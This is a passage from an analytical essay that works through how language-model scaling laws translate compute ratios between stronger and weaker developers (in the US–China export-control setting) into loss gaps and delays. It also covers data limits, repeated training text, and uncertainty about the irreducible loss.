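Kaplan and colleagues' formula has no irreducible loss E, so the same algebra applies to the total loss. With r = 10, the ratio of total losses is 10^0.050, or 1.12, at every scale. The weaker developer's loss is always 12 per cent higher than the stronger developer's, so the difference shrinks as both losses fall. It is 0.18 nats per token when the stronger developer uses 10²⁵ FLOP and the weaker 10²⁴, and 0.14 nats at 10²⁷ against 10²⁶. Any power law with a fixed exponent produces this shrinking difference, with or without an irreducible loss. Including an irreducible loss changes which quantity has the constant ratio and how large the exponent is.

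### The gap at tenfold compute

In Epoch's fit, the reducible loss is 0.143 nats at 10²⁴ FLOP and falls by a factor of 1.51 with every tenfold increase in compute. The corresponding figures in the original Chinchilla fit are 0.207 nats and 1.43. The table pairs each level of compute with a rival that has a tenth as much.

| Stronger developer's compute (FLOP) | R, Epoch's fit | Absolute gap, Epoch's fit | R, original fit | Absolute gap, original fit | Absolute gap, Kaplan's formula |
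|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 0.095 | 0.048 | 0.145 | 0.062 | 0.181 |
| 10²⁶ | 0.063 | 0.032 | 0.101 | 0.043 | 0.161 |
| 10²⁷ | 0.042 | 0.021 | 0.071 | 0.030 | 0.144 |
| 10²⁸ | 0.028 | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.021 | 0.128 |

All of these numbers are extrapolations. The largest fixed compute budget in the Chinchilla experiments was 3×10²¹ FLOP. The weaker developer in the top row has more than 300 times as much, and the bottom row exceeds that budget by a factor of three million. The original fit has a smaller multiplicative gap than Epoch's fit but a larger absolute gap, because its higher reducible loss more than makes up for its lower exponent. Kaplan's formula has the smallest multiplicative gap of the three and by far the largest absolute gap, almost seven times that of Epoch's fit in the 10²⁷ row, partly because it describes different text.

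On Epoch's fit, the gap falls from 2.5 per cent of the total loss in the top row to 0.8 per cent in the bottom row.

The gap halves whenever both developers multiply their compute by 2^(1/γ), which is about 49 on Epoch's fit and 88 on the original fit. If compute grows fivefold a year, somewhat faster than the 4.1-fold trend since 2010, the halving takes 2.4 years on Epoch's fit and 2.8 years on the original. At 4.1-fold growth, it takes 2.8 and 3.2 years. With Kaplan's exponent, the factor is 2²⁰, about a million, which takes 8.6 years at fivefold growth.

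On Epoch's fit, the stronger developer would have to keep raising the compute ratio to stop the loss gap from shrinking. A gap of 0.048 nats requires a ratio of 10 to 1 when the stronger developer has 10²⁵ FLOP, 24 to 1 at 10²⁶, 74 to 1 at 10²⁷ and about 285 to 1 at 10²⁸. Under a cap that holds China's compute at 10 per cent of America's, as Moolenaar proposed, the gap in loss keeps narrowing even as the gap in FLOP widens.

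### The same ratio as a delay

The delay of 1.6 years worked out earlier, for a ratio of 10 to 1 and 4.1-fold growth, is one case of a general formula. Suppose both developers' compute grows by a factor g every year, and the stronger developer's is C₀·g^t in year t. The weaker developer then has

C₀·g^t / r = C₀·g^(t − τ), with τ = ln r / ln g

so it is always where its rival was τ years earlier. At 10 to 1 and fivefold growth, τ is 1.4 years. The exponent γ and the irreducible loss E do not appear in τ. The weaker developer reaches each loss τ years after the stronger one whatever shape the curve has, as long as loss depends on compute alone.

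The absolute gap is therefore the progress that the stronger developer made during the last τ years. On Epoch's fit, if compute grows fivefold a year, each year's progress is three quarters of the previous year's, so a constant delay of 1.4 years corresponds to a smaller loss gap every year. People comparing the same two developers can therefore disagree about whether export controls are losing their force, depending on whether they measure the effect in months or in nats.

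The delay depends on how fast compute grows. If compute only doubled each year, a ratio of 10 to 1 would mean a delay of 3.3 years, and if growth stopped, the weaker developer would never catch up. Kevin Xu expected the controls to weaken as scaling stops being worthwhile, but if developers responded to poor returns by holding compute constant, the ratio and the remaining gap in loss would both stay the same.

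Shared progress in algorithms shortens the delay. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* starts from an earlier estimate that better algorithms made pre-training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times a year. If both developers got such gains at the same time, on top of fivefold yearly growth in compute, the weaker one would reach a given loss 11 months after the stronger one instead of 17. According to the paper, the gains are probably smaller for developers with little compute, and it can account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scales.

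### When the algorithms differ

Suppose the stronger developer's methods are k times as efficient, so that with compute C it reaches the loss its rival's methods would reach with k·C. Its reducible loss is then K·(kC)^(−γ), and the multiplicative gap becomes (k·r)^γ, the same as if the compute ratio were k times larger. With a 10 to 1 advantage in chips, a threefold efficiency advantage makes the effective ratio 30 to 1 and raises the multiple from 1.51 to 1.83. If the weaker developer is more efficient, its advantage divides r, so a tenfold efficiency advantage closes a tenfold compute gap at every scale.

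*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) calls k the compute-equivalent gain, and its main case is DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported using 2.8 million GPU-hours to train the model. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on better chips and performed about as well or worse, so the gain is roughly elevenfold. That appears to cancel a 10 to 1 compute disadvantage. But the two models' chips and training data differ, as the paper acknowledges, and some people doubt DeepSeek's reported GPU-hours. DeepSeek also published its methods, and if an American developer adopts them, k cancels and r is 10 again.

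The argument holds for a constant k but not for a k that grows with compute, since that amounts to a different exponent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* looked for such cases by training small models of several designs and comparing their scaling curves. Transformers with the improvements made since 2017 scaled with nearly the same exponent as transformers without them, and all the constant gains together came to less than tenfold. But the transformer's advantage in compute efficiency over the LSTM, the network design it replaced, grew from 7.9 times at a loss threshold of 3.4 to 29 times at 2.5. Extrapolated to the compute levels of 2017, the factor is about 77. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the exponents depend on an assumed irreducible loss of 1.9, so the trend is better supported than the factor of 77.

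Sanderson and colleagues tested the same idea on two sizes of a small open-source model. Methods they classed as independent of compute gave a combined gain of up to 3.5 times at both sizes. Methods they classed as dependent on compute made the smaller model worse and only matched the baseline at the larger size, so their experiments did not reach the scale where such methods should help.

If only the stronger developer had a method with a higher exponent, the ratio of the weaker developer's reducible loss to the stronger's would grow with scale instead of staying constant. With exponents of 0.178 for the stronger developer and 0.155 for the weaker, the ratio rises by 18 per cent as both scale up compute by three orders of magnitude. The absolute gap still shrinks whenever the ratio exceeds 0.178/0.155, or 1.15. For the difference in exponents to last, the stronger developer would have to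 keep secret a method as important as the transformer, which was published.

### When the allocation or the data differ

Besiroglu and colleagues found that, for runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, their fit is consistent with an optimal ratio anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. Their central estimate at 10²⁶ FLOP is about 16. The loss is nearly flat around its minimum, so training at either end of this range raises it only slightly. If the central estimate is right, training at 4 tokens per parameter raises the reducible loss by 3 per cent, and training at 40 raises it by 1 per cent. If only one developer trained at 4, the effect on its loss would be the same as losing 16 per cent of its compute.

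Deliberate departures from the loss-minimising number of tokens per parameter are larger. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) note in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that developers who want models that are cheap to run may use 2,000 tokens per parameter. On Epoch's fit, this raises the reducible loss at 10²⁶ FLOP by 39 per cent, as much as cutting compute by five sixths would. A stronger developer that trains this way loses most of a tenfold compute advantage over a weaker one that trains for the lowest loss. If both train this way, the ratio of their reducible losses hardly changes. With tokens per parameter held constant, the model term falls as C^(−α/2) and the data term as C^(−β/2), so tenfold compute divides them by 1.49 and 1.52. The absolute gap is about 39 per cent larger than if both trained for the lowest loss, and shrinks at nearly the same rate.

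Differences in training text also affect the gap. Kaplan and colleagues found that when they tested models on text unlike the training text, the loss was higher by a roughly constant amount but fell along with the loss on the training text. If the weaker developer's text resembles the test text less than its rival's does, the absolute gap becomes R_strong·(r^γ − 1) plus a constant, and only the first term shrinks with scale.

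### When both developers run out of text

Compute-optimal training needs more text every year. In Epoch's fit, the best number of tokens grows as C^0.49, so four times the compute needs nearly twice as much text. Kim and colleagues estimate that web text grows 3 per cent a year. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also says that web data grows roughly linearly while compute grows exponentially, and concludes that data is the true limit in the long run.

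Suppose both developers can use the same 3×10¹³ tokens and no more. The figure is an assumption, about 21 times what DeepMind used for Chinchilla. On Epoch's fit the limit starts to bind at 3.5×10²⁶ FLOP. At 10²⁷ FLOP the optimum would be 50 trillion tokens, and at 10²⁸ it would be 155 trillion. (The first of the three methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used implies even more, 216 trillion tokens at 1.3×10²⁸.) Past the limit, extra compute can only buy a larger model, N = C/(6U), where U is the stock of tokens, and the loss becomes

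L = (E + B/U^β) + A/N^α

With 3×10¹³ tokens, the data term is now a constant 0.0245 nats. It effectively adds to the irreducible loss, raising the floor from 1.817 to 1.842. The weaker developer's loss above the old floor is no longer a fixed multiple of the stronger developer's.

| Stronger against weaker (FLOP) | Ratio, unlimited text | Ratio, capped text | Absolute gap, unlimited text | Absolute gap, capped text | Tokens per parameter, stronger developer, capped |
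|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ against 10²⁶ | 1.51 | 1.48 | 0.021 | 0.020 | 5.4 |
| 10²⁸ against 10²⁷ | 1.51 | 1.30 | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.54 |
| 10²⁹ against 10²⁸ | 1.51 | 1.16 | 0.009 | 0.004 | 0.05 |

In the top row, the cap binds only the stronger developer. Once it binds both, the absolute gap shrinks as C^(−α) with α = 0.348 instead of 0.178, so it halves with every 7.3-fold increase in compute instead of every 49-fold. If compute grows fivefold a year, halving takes 15 months. The multiplicative gap falls towards 1 if reducible loss is still measured from the old floor, because a growing share of each developer's reducible loss comes from the same missing text. Measured from the new floor of 1.842, the multiplicative gap would again be constant, at 10^0.348 or 2.2, which is larger than before.

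The bottom row lies outside the range the fit can support. The five outliers that Besiroglu and colleagues dropped all had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Among the runs with little data, some larger models had losses up to 70 per cent higher than others with similar compute. If that happened at the frontier, it would raise the loss more for the developer with the larger model and close the gap sooner.

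### Reading the same text again

A developer that has run out of text can train on it repeatedly. Hoffmann and colleagues used less than one full pass through their data, so their law gives no guidance on this. In 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues extended the law to repeated text. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises their finding as almost no loss of quality up to about four passes, meaningful gains up to about 16, and none after 40. They replaced the number of tokens with an effective number,

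D_eff = U·(1 + m*·(1 − e^(−m/m*)))

where m is the number of passes after the first and m* is a fitted constant. For small m the expression is close to U·(1 + m), so a repeated token counts almost as much as a new one. For large m it levels off at U·(1 + m*). The data term then has a floor again, only a lower one.

If repeated text were as useful as fresh text, four passes over 3×10¹³ tokens would be equivalent to training on 1.2×10¹⁴ tokens. On Epoch's fit, training would then reach the data limit at 5.9×10²⁷ FLOP instead of 3.5×10²⁶, which is 1.8 years later if compute grows fivefold a year.

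Research from 2026 is less kind to repetition. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, with up to 16 passes. They fitted the Chinchilla law to the single-pass runs, used it to predict the others as if every repeated token were new, and looked at the error. It grew faster than in proportion to the number of extra passes, and it was worse for larger models and smaller stocks of text. In its simplest form their law adds a penalty to Chinchilla's:

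L = E + A/N^α + B/(U·(1 + m))^β + P·m·N/U

where P is a fitted constant. The effective-data formula can only describe repeated text that stops helping, whereas this one can describe text that does harm. Beyond some budget, its more flexible version recommends a larger model and fewer passes.

Lovelace and colleagues then trained the models that each law recommended. With 500 million unique tokens and 10¹⁹ FLOP, the Chinchilla recommendation of 390 million parameters and 8 passes gave a perplexity (e raised to the loss) of 18.95, and their own recommendation of 700 million parameters and 5 passes gave 18.48. When they doubled the compute, the Chinchilla recommendation (now 10 passes) got worse, at 20.44, while theirs (now 2.2 billion parameters and 3 passes) improved to 17.73. In this test, a developer with half the compute and the better allocation would therefore have reached a loss 0.10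 nats lower than one that followed the Chinchilla law, though these models are tiny by frontier standards.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, go further and locate a point where compute stops helping. They trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters for 1 to 16 passes and compared each run with two others of the same model size, one that saw the same text once and one that saw only fresh text for the same compute. A token on its second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. The extra loss from repetition, in bits per byte, followed

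ΔL = 0.0203·z^1.07, with z = m·N/U

and counting the embedding parameters in N made any further correction for model size unnecessary. For a stock of 1 billion tokens, the lowest predicted loss came at 297 million parameters and 5.6 passes, which is about 10¹⁹ FLOP. Within the range of their experiments, any way of spending more raised the loss. Two developers with 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP and the same billion tokens would then do best to train the same model, and the gap between them would be zero.

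That result depends on the training recipe. Weight decay discourages memorisation by shrinking the parameters slightly at every step. Chai and Xiong did not use it, and they say that models larger than those they tested, trained on few tokens per parameter, could still improve. Lovelace and colleagues found that strong weight decay cut their penalty coefficient by about 70 per cent.

Chai and Xiong report that four passes over the data at 20 tokens per parameter raise loss by about 0.01 bits per byte compared with fresh text, which they consider consistent with the finding that four passes are nearly as good as new data. At four bytes per token, this penalty is 0.028 nats per token. On Epoch's fit, the loss gap between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP is 0.021 nats. If the penalty carried over to models ten thousand times larger, which nobody has tested, it would exceed the loss reduction from a tenfold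 compute advantage.

### Compute that substitutes for text

With enough regularisation (techniques, weight decay among them, that stop a model from memorising its training text), more compute keeps helping on a fixed stock, though towards a limit. Kim and colleagues gave themselves 200 million tokens and unlimited compute. With the usual recipe, a model of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million, however many passes they chose. When they tuned weight decay for every size, up to more than 30 times the customary value, the loss fell steadily, even at 0.14 tokens per parameter:

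L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is in billions of parameters. They fitted this curve to only four model sizes. Taken at face value, it puts a model of 10 billion parameters 0.045 nats ahead of one with 1 billion, and a model of 100 billion only 0.004 nats ahead of one with 10 billion. Each tenfold step takes away about nine tenths of the gap, while on Epoch's fit with unlimited text it takes away a third.

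The limit of 3.43 is specific to the recipe. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained 300-million-parameter models lowered it to 3.34, and tuning each model for use in such an ensemble lowered it to 3.27. The total improvement of 0.16 nats is more than three times the gain from increasing model size from 1 to 10 billion parameters. Combining large ensembles with large models matched the loss the baseline would have reached with 5.17 times as much text.

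Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, got a smaller gain by training on each passage twice, once unchanged and once with randomly masked words. This was worth about 1.3 times as much text but required a second forward pass on every batch. Both methods turn compute into something like extra data, so the developer with more compute can use them more. On Epoch's fit, a 5.17-fold gain on a stock of 3×10¹³ tokens would lower the data term by 0.011 nats. That is slightly more than the 0.010-nat advantage of 10²⁸ FLOP over 10²⁷ on capped text. The estimate extrapolates from a stock 150,000 times smaller.

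Xu and colleagues also found that the additive form of the Chinchilla law fails when text is scarce. In their grid of five model sizes and four stocks of text, the benefit of extra text grew with model size. Their alternative, SoftQ, joins the two terms inside an outer power. Its typical error on the 20 runs was 0.008 nats, against 0.027 for Chinchilla. When they fitted both laws without the runs on the largest stock and then predicted those runs, the errors were 0.006 and 0.031. Under SoftQ, loss also levels off as the model grows, at a value that depends only on the amount of unique text, so a shared cap on text still drives the ratio to 1. The ratio approaches 1 sooner than under the additive law, because the shortage raises loss more for the developer with the larger model.

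This assumes that the two developers share the same stock of training data. If the stronger one had 3×10¹³ tokens and the weaker one half as many, their data terms in Epoch's fit would differ by 0.007 nats. Extra compute could not remove that difference, and by 10²⁹ FLOP it would be larger than the 0.004 nats that a tenfold compute ratio still provides.

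## How well the irreducible loss is known

As the coin example showed, the multiplicative gap is sensitive to the value of the irreducible loss E. An error in E matters more as models improve, because the reducible loss shrinks while the error stays the same. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated E at 1.82 nats per token, with a standard error of 0.03. In their fit, 0.03 is about a third of the reducible loss at 10²⁵ FLOP and slightly more than the entire reducible loss at 10²⁸ FLOP.

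### Inferring a floor from a slight bend

Nobody can measure E directly. Researchers infer it from the way the loss curve bends over the range of compute they can afford, and three training runs are enough to show how delicate this is. Suppose the runs are equally spaced on a logarithmic compute axis. If the reducible loss follows a power law, it falls by the same factor from the first run to the second as from the second to the third, so R₁·R₃ = R₂². Writing each R as L − E and solving for E gives

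E = (L₁·L₃ − L₂²) / (L₁ + L₃ − 2L₂)

The denominator is twice the gap between the middle loss and the average of the outer two. On Epoch's fit, the losses at 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP are 2.553, 2.305 and 2.141 nats, so the gap is only 0.042 nats. Epoch could read losses off the original chart to within about 0.01 nats, and an error of that size in the middle loss changes the gap by about a quarter. The table varies the middle loss and keeps the outer two fixed.

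| Middle loss | E | γ | Reducible loss at 10²⁵ FLOP | Multiplicative gap at 10 to 1 | Absolute gap, 10²⁵ against 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.295 | 1.911 | 0.223 | 0.049 | 1.67 | 0.033 |
| 2.305 | 1.817 | 0.178 | 0.095 | 1.51 | 0.048 |
| 2.315 | 1.662 | 0.135 | 0.189 | 1.36 | 0.069 |

As in the published fits, a higher E comes with a steeper exponent. The three curves differ by at most 0.02 nats at any of the three runs, but at a thousand times the compute of the last run, their reducible losses differ almost fourfold. The absolute gap between two losses also varies by a factor of two across the curves. E cancels out of this gap, but that helps only when both losses have been measured, because a forecast of either one still depends on the fit.

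Real studies use dozens or hundreds of runs, so random errors largely average out, but this doesn't remove errors that many runs share, such as tuning that gets slightly worse as models grow.

Extrapolating a short way beyond the data hardly tests E. At 5×10²² FLOP, five times the compute of the last run, the three curves predict 2.071, 2.060 and 2.048 nats, a spread of about 1 per cent. In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) fitted the law to their smaller budgets and predicted the best text loss at a budget five times larger than any in the fit. The forecasts for their two model designs were off by 1.03 and 0.87 per cent. Errors of that size are small enough for planning a training run but too large to distinguish the three curves.

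Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, had the same problem with their own data. They trained small models that predict text one byte at a time, and fitted the Chinchilla formula to 78 combinations of model size and training data. They fitted it with E fixed at 0.593 bits per byte, with E fixed at 0.638, and with E fitted along with the other parameters. The typical errors were 0.0193, 0.0200 and 0.0191 bits per byte, respectively. When they left out one model size at a time and predicted it from the others, the errors were 0.0290, 0.0303 and 0.0304, so fitting E gave the worst predictions, though only by 0.0001.

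### Fits that agree on the data and disagree beyond it

The usual fitting procedure obscures this ambiguity because it produces only one set of parameters. It starts from a grid of guesses for the five parameters, improves each guess step by step until no small change helps, and keeps the best result. Researchers can't tell from this procedure whether a better fit exists elsewhere, or whether very different parameters fit nearly as well.

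Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) examined both questions in *Ambiguous Fits*, using four published sets of training runs, including Epoch's reconstruction of the Chinchilla data and the runs behind Meta's Llama 3. They ran the procedure from 3,125 starting points on each set. Then, among parameter values that matched the data at least as well, they searched for those that predicted the highest and lowest loss at 300 times the compute of the largest run. The compute needed to reach the same target loss differed between these fits by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the data set. The search was approximate, so the true ranges are at least this wide.

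Part of the spread comes from careless minimisation. On the four sets, the standard procedure stopped at a fitting error 2 to 180 per cent above the lowest possible. The data also contribute. On a synthetic set of runs, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two fits whose errors were within 1 per cent of the lowest possible but whose compute estimates differed 75-fold.

One study searched for the lowest possible fitting error with a method that rules out whole regions of parameter values at once. It first rewrote the law so that raising any parameter never lowers the predicted loss for any training run. Within a box of parameter values, the lowest corner then gives the lowest prediction for each run and the highest corner gives the highest. If a run's measured loss lies outside that interval, every fit in the box misses it by at least the distance to the interval. Adding up these minimum misses over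 all the runs gives a minimum error for the box. If this exceeds the error of the best fit found so far, the algorithm discards the box. Otherwise it cuts the box in two and tests each half. The search ends once the best fit's error is provably within a chosen margin of the lowest possible error.

In a simpler synthetic example with one resource, the near-optimal fits form a long curved strip in the space of E, A and the exponent. This is a more general form of the trade-off in the three-run table, although Mlodozeniec and Frei accepted fits with errors up to about 90 times the minimum to make the strip visible in the picture.

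These ranges are not confidence intervals, because Mlodozeniec and Frei do not weigh the fits by plausibility, and a fit with nearly the lowest error may still need an implausible exponent. But the uncertainty about the curve, a factor of 14, is larger than the compute ratio of 10 that policy discussions assume between American and Chinese developers. The delay between two developers does not depend on the shape of the curve, so this uncertainty does not affect it.

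Other conclusions also hold when E is wrong. Chen and colleagues compared two designs for models that read both images and text. One uses a separate pretrained network to process images, and the other feeds image patches directly into the language model. Their data on the multimodal task covered six compute budgets per design, spanning about a factor of ten. They assumed that both designs have the same E for each task, and said that their runs do not identify it. The fitted values were 0.607 for text and 0.403 for text that accompanies images.

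They then varied E from 5 per cent to 145 per cent of its fitted value, refitting the exponents each time. The design without the image network had the steeper multimodal exponent at every value. Within 10 per cent of the fitted E, the difference between the two exponents stayed at about 0.08, and the fitting error rose by at most 27 per cent. But the exponents themselves changed a great deal over the full range, and the one for the design with the image network fell from 0.300 to 0.144 when E was 5 per cent of its fitted value. The point at which the design without the image network catches up is about six times beyond the largest multimodal budget, and it ranged from 4.8×10²¹ to 9.0×10²¹ FLOP when E changed by only 10 per cent either way.

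So a fit can show with some confidence which of two developers has the steeper curve, even when it can't determine how steep either curve is. Chen and colleagues' approach requires both developers' losses to approach the same floor, which is a safe assumption if E is the entropy of the test text and less safe if E depends on how the models were built.

### What the constant might stand for

If E is the entropy of the text, it is the entropy given whatever the model can see. In symbols it is H(Y|X), the uncertainty about the next token Y that remains after one knows the context X. Suppose a longer context adds some further text Z. The uncertainty then splits into two parts:

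H(Y|X) = H(Y|X,Z) + I(Y;Z|X)

The last term is the conditional mutual information, the amount by which knowing Z reduces the uncertainty about Y when X is already known. It is never negative, so more context can lower the entropy but never raise it. For example, an email may refer to "the meeting on" some day of the week. An ideal predictor can be certain of the day if the invitation is in its context window, but otherwise has to spread its probability over several days.

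The E fitted to a task also combines uncertainty that more information would remove with uncertainty that it would not. A model that answers customers' questions without access to their orders would have a lower irreducible loss if it had the order records, but no records would help a model predict dice rolls. E therefore depends on what the developer puts in the prompt. A developer with better tools for finding relevant documents can lower E for its own models without training them further, and a scaling law for training compute does not capture that advantage.

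E depends on the text too. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues scored Qwen2.5-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on two samples of web pages under the same context limit. Its loss was 0.692 bits per byte on pages from the C4 dataset, collected in 2019, and 0.570 on pages collected in August 2026. This difference is almost three times the gap between the two frontier models compared below, but the models' scores are not enough to determine how much of it comes from the entropy of the two samples.

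A second possibility is that E describes the limit of a particular way of training. The constant in a fit includes any part of the loss that doesn't change with the variable being studied. For Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' byte-level models, the estimated floor with unlimited data is 0.593 bits per byte. When every model is trained on the same 8.5 billion bytes, the data term becomes a constant, and the floor that larger models approach rises to 0.948. Someone who varied only model size and took this floor to be the entropy of the text would overestimate it by about 60%, if 0.593 is the true entropy. Henighan and colleagues similarly found fitted constants above zero for mathematics problems with completely determined answers, whose true entropy is zero.

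E could also be a term that falls so slowly that it looks constant over the range of the experiments. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues averaged the predictions of several separately trained models of about the same size, which lowers the loss wherever the models disagree. This let them split the reducible loss into a part that averaging removes and a part that all the models share. For pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models, the first part falls with model size as N^(−0.118), more slowly than the second, which falls as N^(−0.276).

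A single power law for the whole reducible loss and a sum of two power laws fit existing models about equally well, but they predict different losses for larger models. Under the two-term law, the slower-falling term makes up a growing share of the reducible loss as models grow. If one developer's models are always ten times as large as another's, the ratio of the smaller model's reducible loss to the larger's therefore falls towards 10^0.118, or 1.31, whereas a single power law would keep it constant. On Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' central estimate, the slower-falling term makes up a third of the reducible loss at a trillion parameters for the Qwen pairs. Varying only the irreducible loss E moves that share between 17 and 42 per cent.

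For every family of public models, the share of the reducible loss that averaging can remove grows with model size if the irreducible loss E is above about 0.29 bits per byte, and shrinks if E is zero. The lowest E that the fit allows on the recent text is 0.375 bits per byte, so it is fairly certain that the share grows with model size, but how much it grows is uncertain.

Some formulas, like Kaplan and colleagues', have no constant at all. Farseer, a more flexible law that Houyi Li and colleagues proposed in 2025, replaces the constant and the model term of the Chinchilla formula with one expression,

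exp(a·N^c + b)

where a, b and c are fitted constants. This is the loss that a model of N parameters would have with unlimited data. If c is positive, then a has to be negative for larger models to do better, and the expression falls to zero as N grows. The irreducible loss of such a law is zero by construction. If c is negative, the limit is e^b instead. A small change in one fitted exponent, which data from a narrow range of model sizes can hardly fix, therefore decides whether the law has a floor.

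A scaling law without a floor may still predict losses better than one with a floor, as long as nobody takes its limit of zero literally. The multiplicative gap, however, depends on that limit, which is hard to determine. In code, for example, much of a program follows from the lines before it, so an entropy near zero is less implausible than in prose, but names and comments still leave the programmer some real choice.

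### The entropy of English

Attempts to measure the entropy of text without a scaling law long predate language models. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon asked people to guess a passage one letter at a time and counted how many guesses each letter took. From the counts he calculated upper and lower limits on the entropy, which were 1.3 and 0.6 bits per letter when people could see the 100 preceding letters. In *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English* (1978), Thomas Cover and Roger King had people bet money on the next letter instead. Someone who bets in proportion to the true probabilities earns the most in the long run, so the growth of a player's winnings puts an upper limit on the entropy. Their estimate was about 1.3 bits per letter.

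One letter of English takes up about one byte, so these results are roughly comparable with language models' bits per byte. They are not exactly comparable because Shannon, like Cover and King, used only 26 letters and a space, while a language model also has to predict capitals, punctuation and digits. The table converts estimates in nats per token to bits per byte at four bytes per token.

| Estimate | Basis | Bits per letter or byte |
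|---|---|---|
| Shannon | People's guesses, 100 letters of context | 0.6 to 1.3 |
| Cover and King | People's bets | about 1.3 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Crossing of two power laws at 1.7 nats per token | 0.61 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Fitted E of 1.69 nats per token | 0.61 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | Fitted E of 1.82 nats per token | 0.66 |
| Ravanbakhsh and colleagues | Extrapolation from public models, 512-byte context | 0.59 |
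| Ravanbakhsh and colleagues | Fit on web text from 2026, up to 1,024 tokens of context | 0.46 |

The close agreement around 0.6 is partly luck, because it depends on assuming four bytes per token. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that older open models average 4.7 bytes per token on their 2026 web text. At that rate, the three estimates in nats come to between 0.52 and 0.56 bits per byte.

The models have also reached losses below Shannon's lower limit. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base has a loss of 0.481 bits per byte on the recent web text. Its predictions use up to 1,024 tokens of context (about 4,800 bytes), while Shannon's readers had 100 letters. It was also trained on far more text than any person has read, and web pages contain a lot of predictable boilerplate. Shannon's lower limit was also valid only for readers who always guess in the best possible order.

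Since the KL divergence is never negative, a model's loss on text it has never seen is an upper limit on the entropy of that text, and so on E, give or take sampling error. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used this limit to correct their own fit. They estimated a shared E for the recent web text from 28 measurements on five families of public models, in which the largest model had about 15 billion parameters. They refitted the other parameters for each candidate value of E and kept every candidate whose error was within about 26 per cent of the lowest. This gave a range from 0.375 to 0.508 bits per byte, with a best value of 0.458.

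The top of that range was impossible because existing models had already reached lower losses. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had scored 0.481, and Kimi-K2-Base, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, had scored 0.491. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues therefore cut the range off at 0.481. A standard fit without the two large models would have accepted floors higher than losses that existing models had reached.

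Models also had losses below the estimated E on older text. In one comparison on C4, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues kept E at an earlier estimate of 0.630 bits per byte. On the same 96 passages, DeepSeek-V3-Base had a loss of 0.621, and Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Base had 0.602. Either the estimate was too high or these models had seen some of the passages in training, which would let their loss drop below the entropy. The second explanation is plausible because C4 has been on the web for years. To reduce this risk, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used pages from 2026 for most of their work.

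### The gap between two models

The byte-level study by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues illustrates how uncertainty about the irreducible loss affects a comparison between models. They scored Kimi-K2-Base and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, which have been through pre-training only, with at most 512 bytes of context. Kimi-K2-Base had a loss of 0.638 bits per byte and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base 0.682, an absolute gap of 0.044 bits per byte, or about 0.12 nats per token at four bytes per token.

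The multiplicative gap is

R_weak / R_strong = 1 + (L_weak − L_strong) / (L_strong − E)

The numerator of the fraction is fixed at 0.044, so the ratio depends entirely on how far the stronger model is from the floor.

| Assumed E (bits per byte) | Reducible loss, Kimi-K2-Base | Reducible loss, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | Multiplicative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.638 | 0.682 | 1.07 |
| 0.500 | 0.138 | 0.182 | 1.3 |
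| 0.593 | 0.044 | 0.089 | 2.0 |
| 0.615 | 0.022 | 0.066 | 3.0 |
| 0.630 | 0.008 | 0.052 | 6.8 |

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use 0.593 as their working value of the irreducible loss E and vary it up to 0.638, the loss that Kimi-K2-Base has already reached. As E rises over that range, the multiplicative gap grows from 2 to infinity. Below 0.593 the gap changes much more slowly, because E is then far from both losses.

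A multiplicative gap of M corresponds to an effective compute ratio of M^(1/γ). With Epoch's γ of 0.178, the gap of 2.0 would mean that Kimi-K2-Base had 49 times the effective compute of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base. The gap of 1.3 would mean about 5 times, and the gap of 1.07 only 1.5 times. These figures combine an E from one assumption with an exponent from another. If E is zero, the exponent that fits the data is closer to Kaplan's 0.050, and the gap of 1.07 then means 3.8 times. Taking E and γ from the same fit narrows the range, but the evidence here does not support a single number, and the exponents come from other text and much smaller models.

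Which of the two models has the lower loss also depends on how one measures it. On the recent web text, with up to 1,024 tokens of context, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base has the lower loss, at 0.481 bits per byte against 0.491 for Kimi-K2-Base. With the best-fitting E of 0.458, Kimi-K2-Base has 1.4 times the reducible loss of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base. With E at the bottom of its allowed range, the ratio is 1.09. The absolute gap is about 0.009 bits per byte, a fifth of the earlier gap and in the opposite direction.

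Ravanbakhsh and colleagues changed both the text and the context length between the two tests, so their results don't show which change caused the reversal. One model may make better use of a long context, or one may have trained on text more like the 2026 pages. The absolute gap doesn't depend on E, but it does depend on the test text and context length, and changing them can change which of two models this close is ahead.

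## What a loss gap means over a stretch of text

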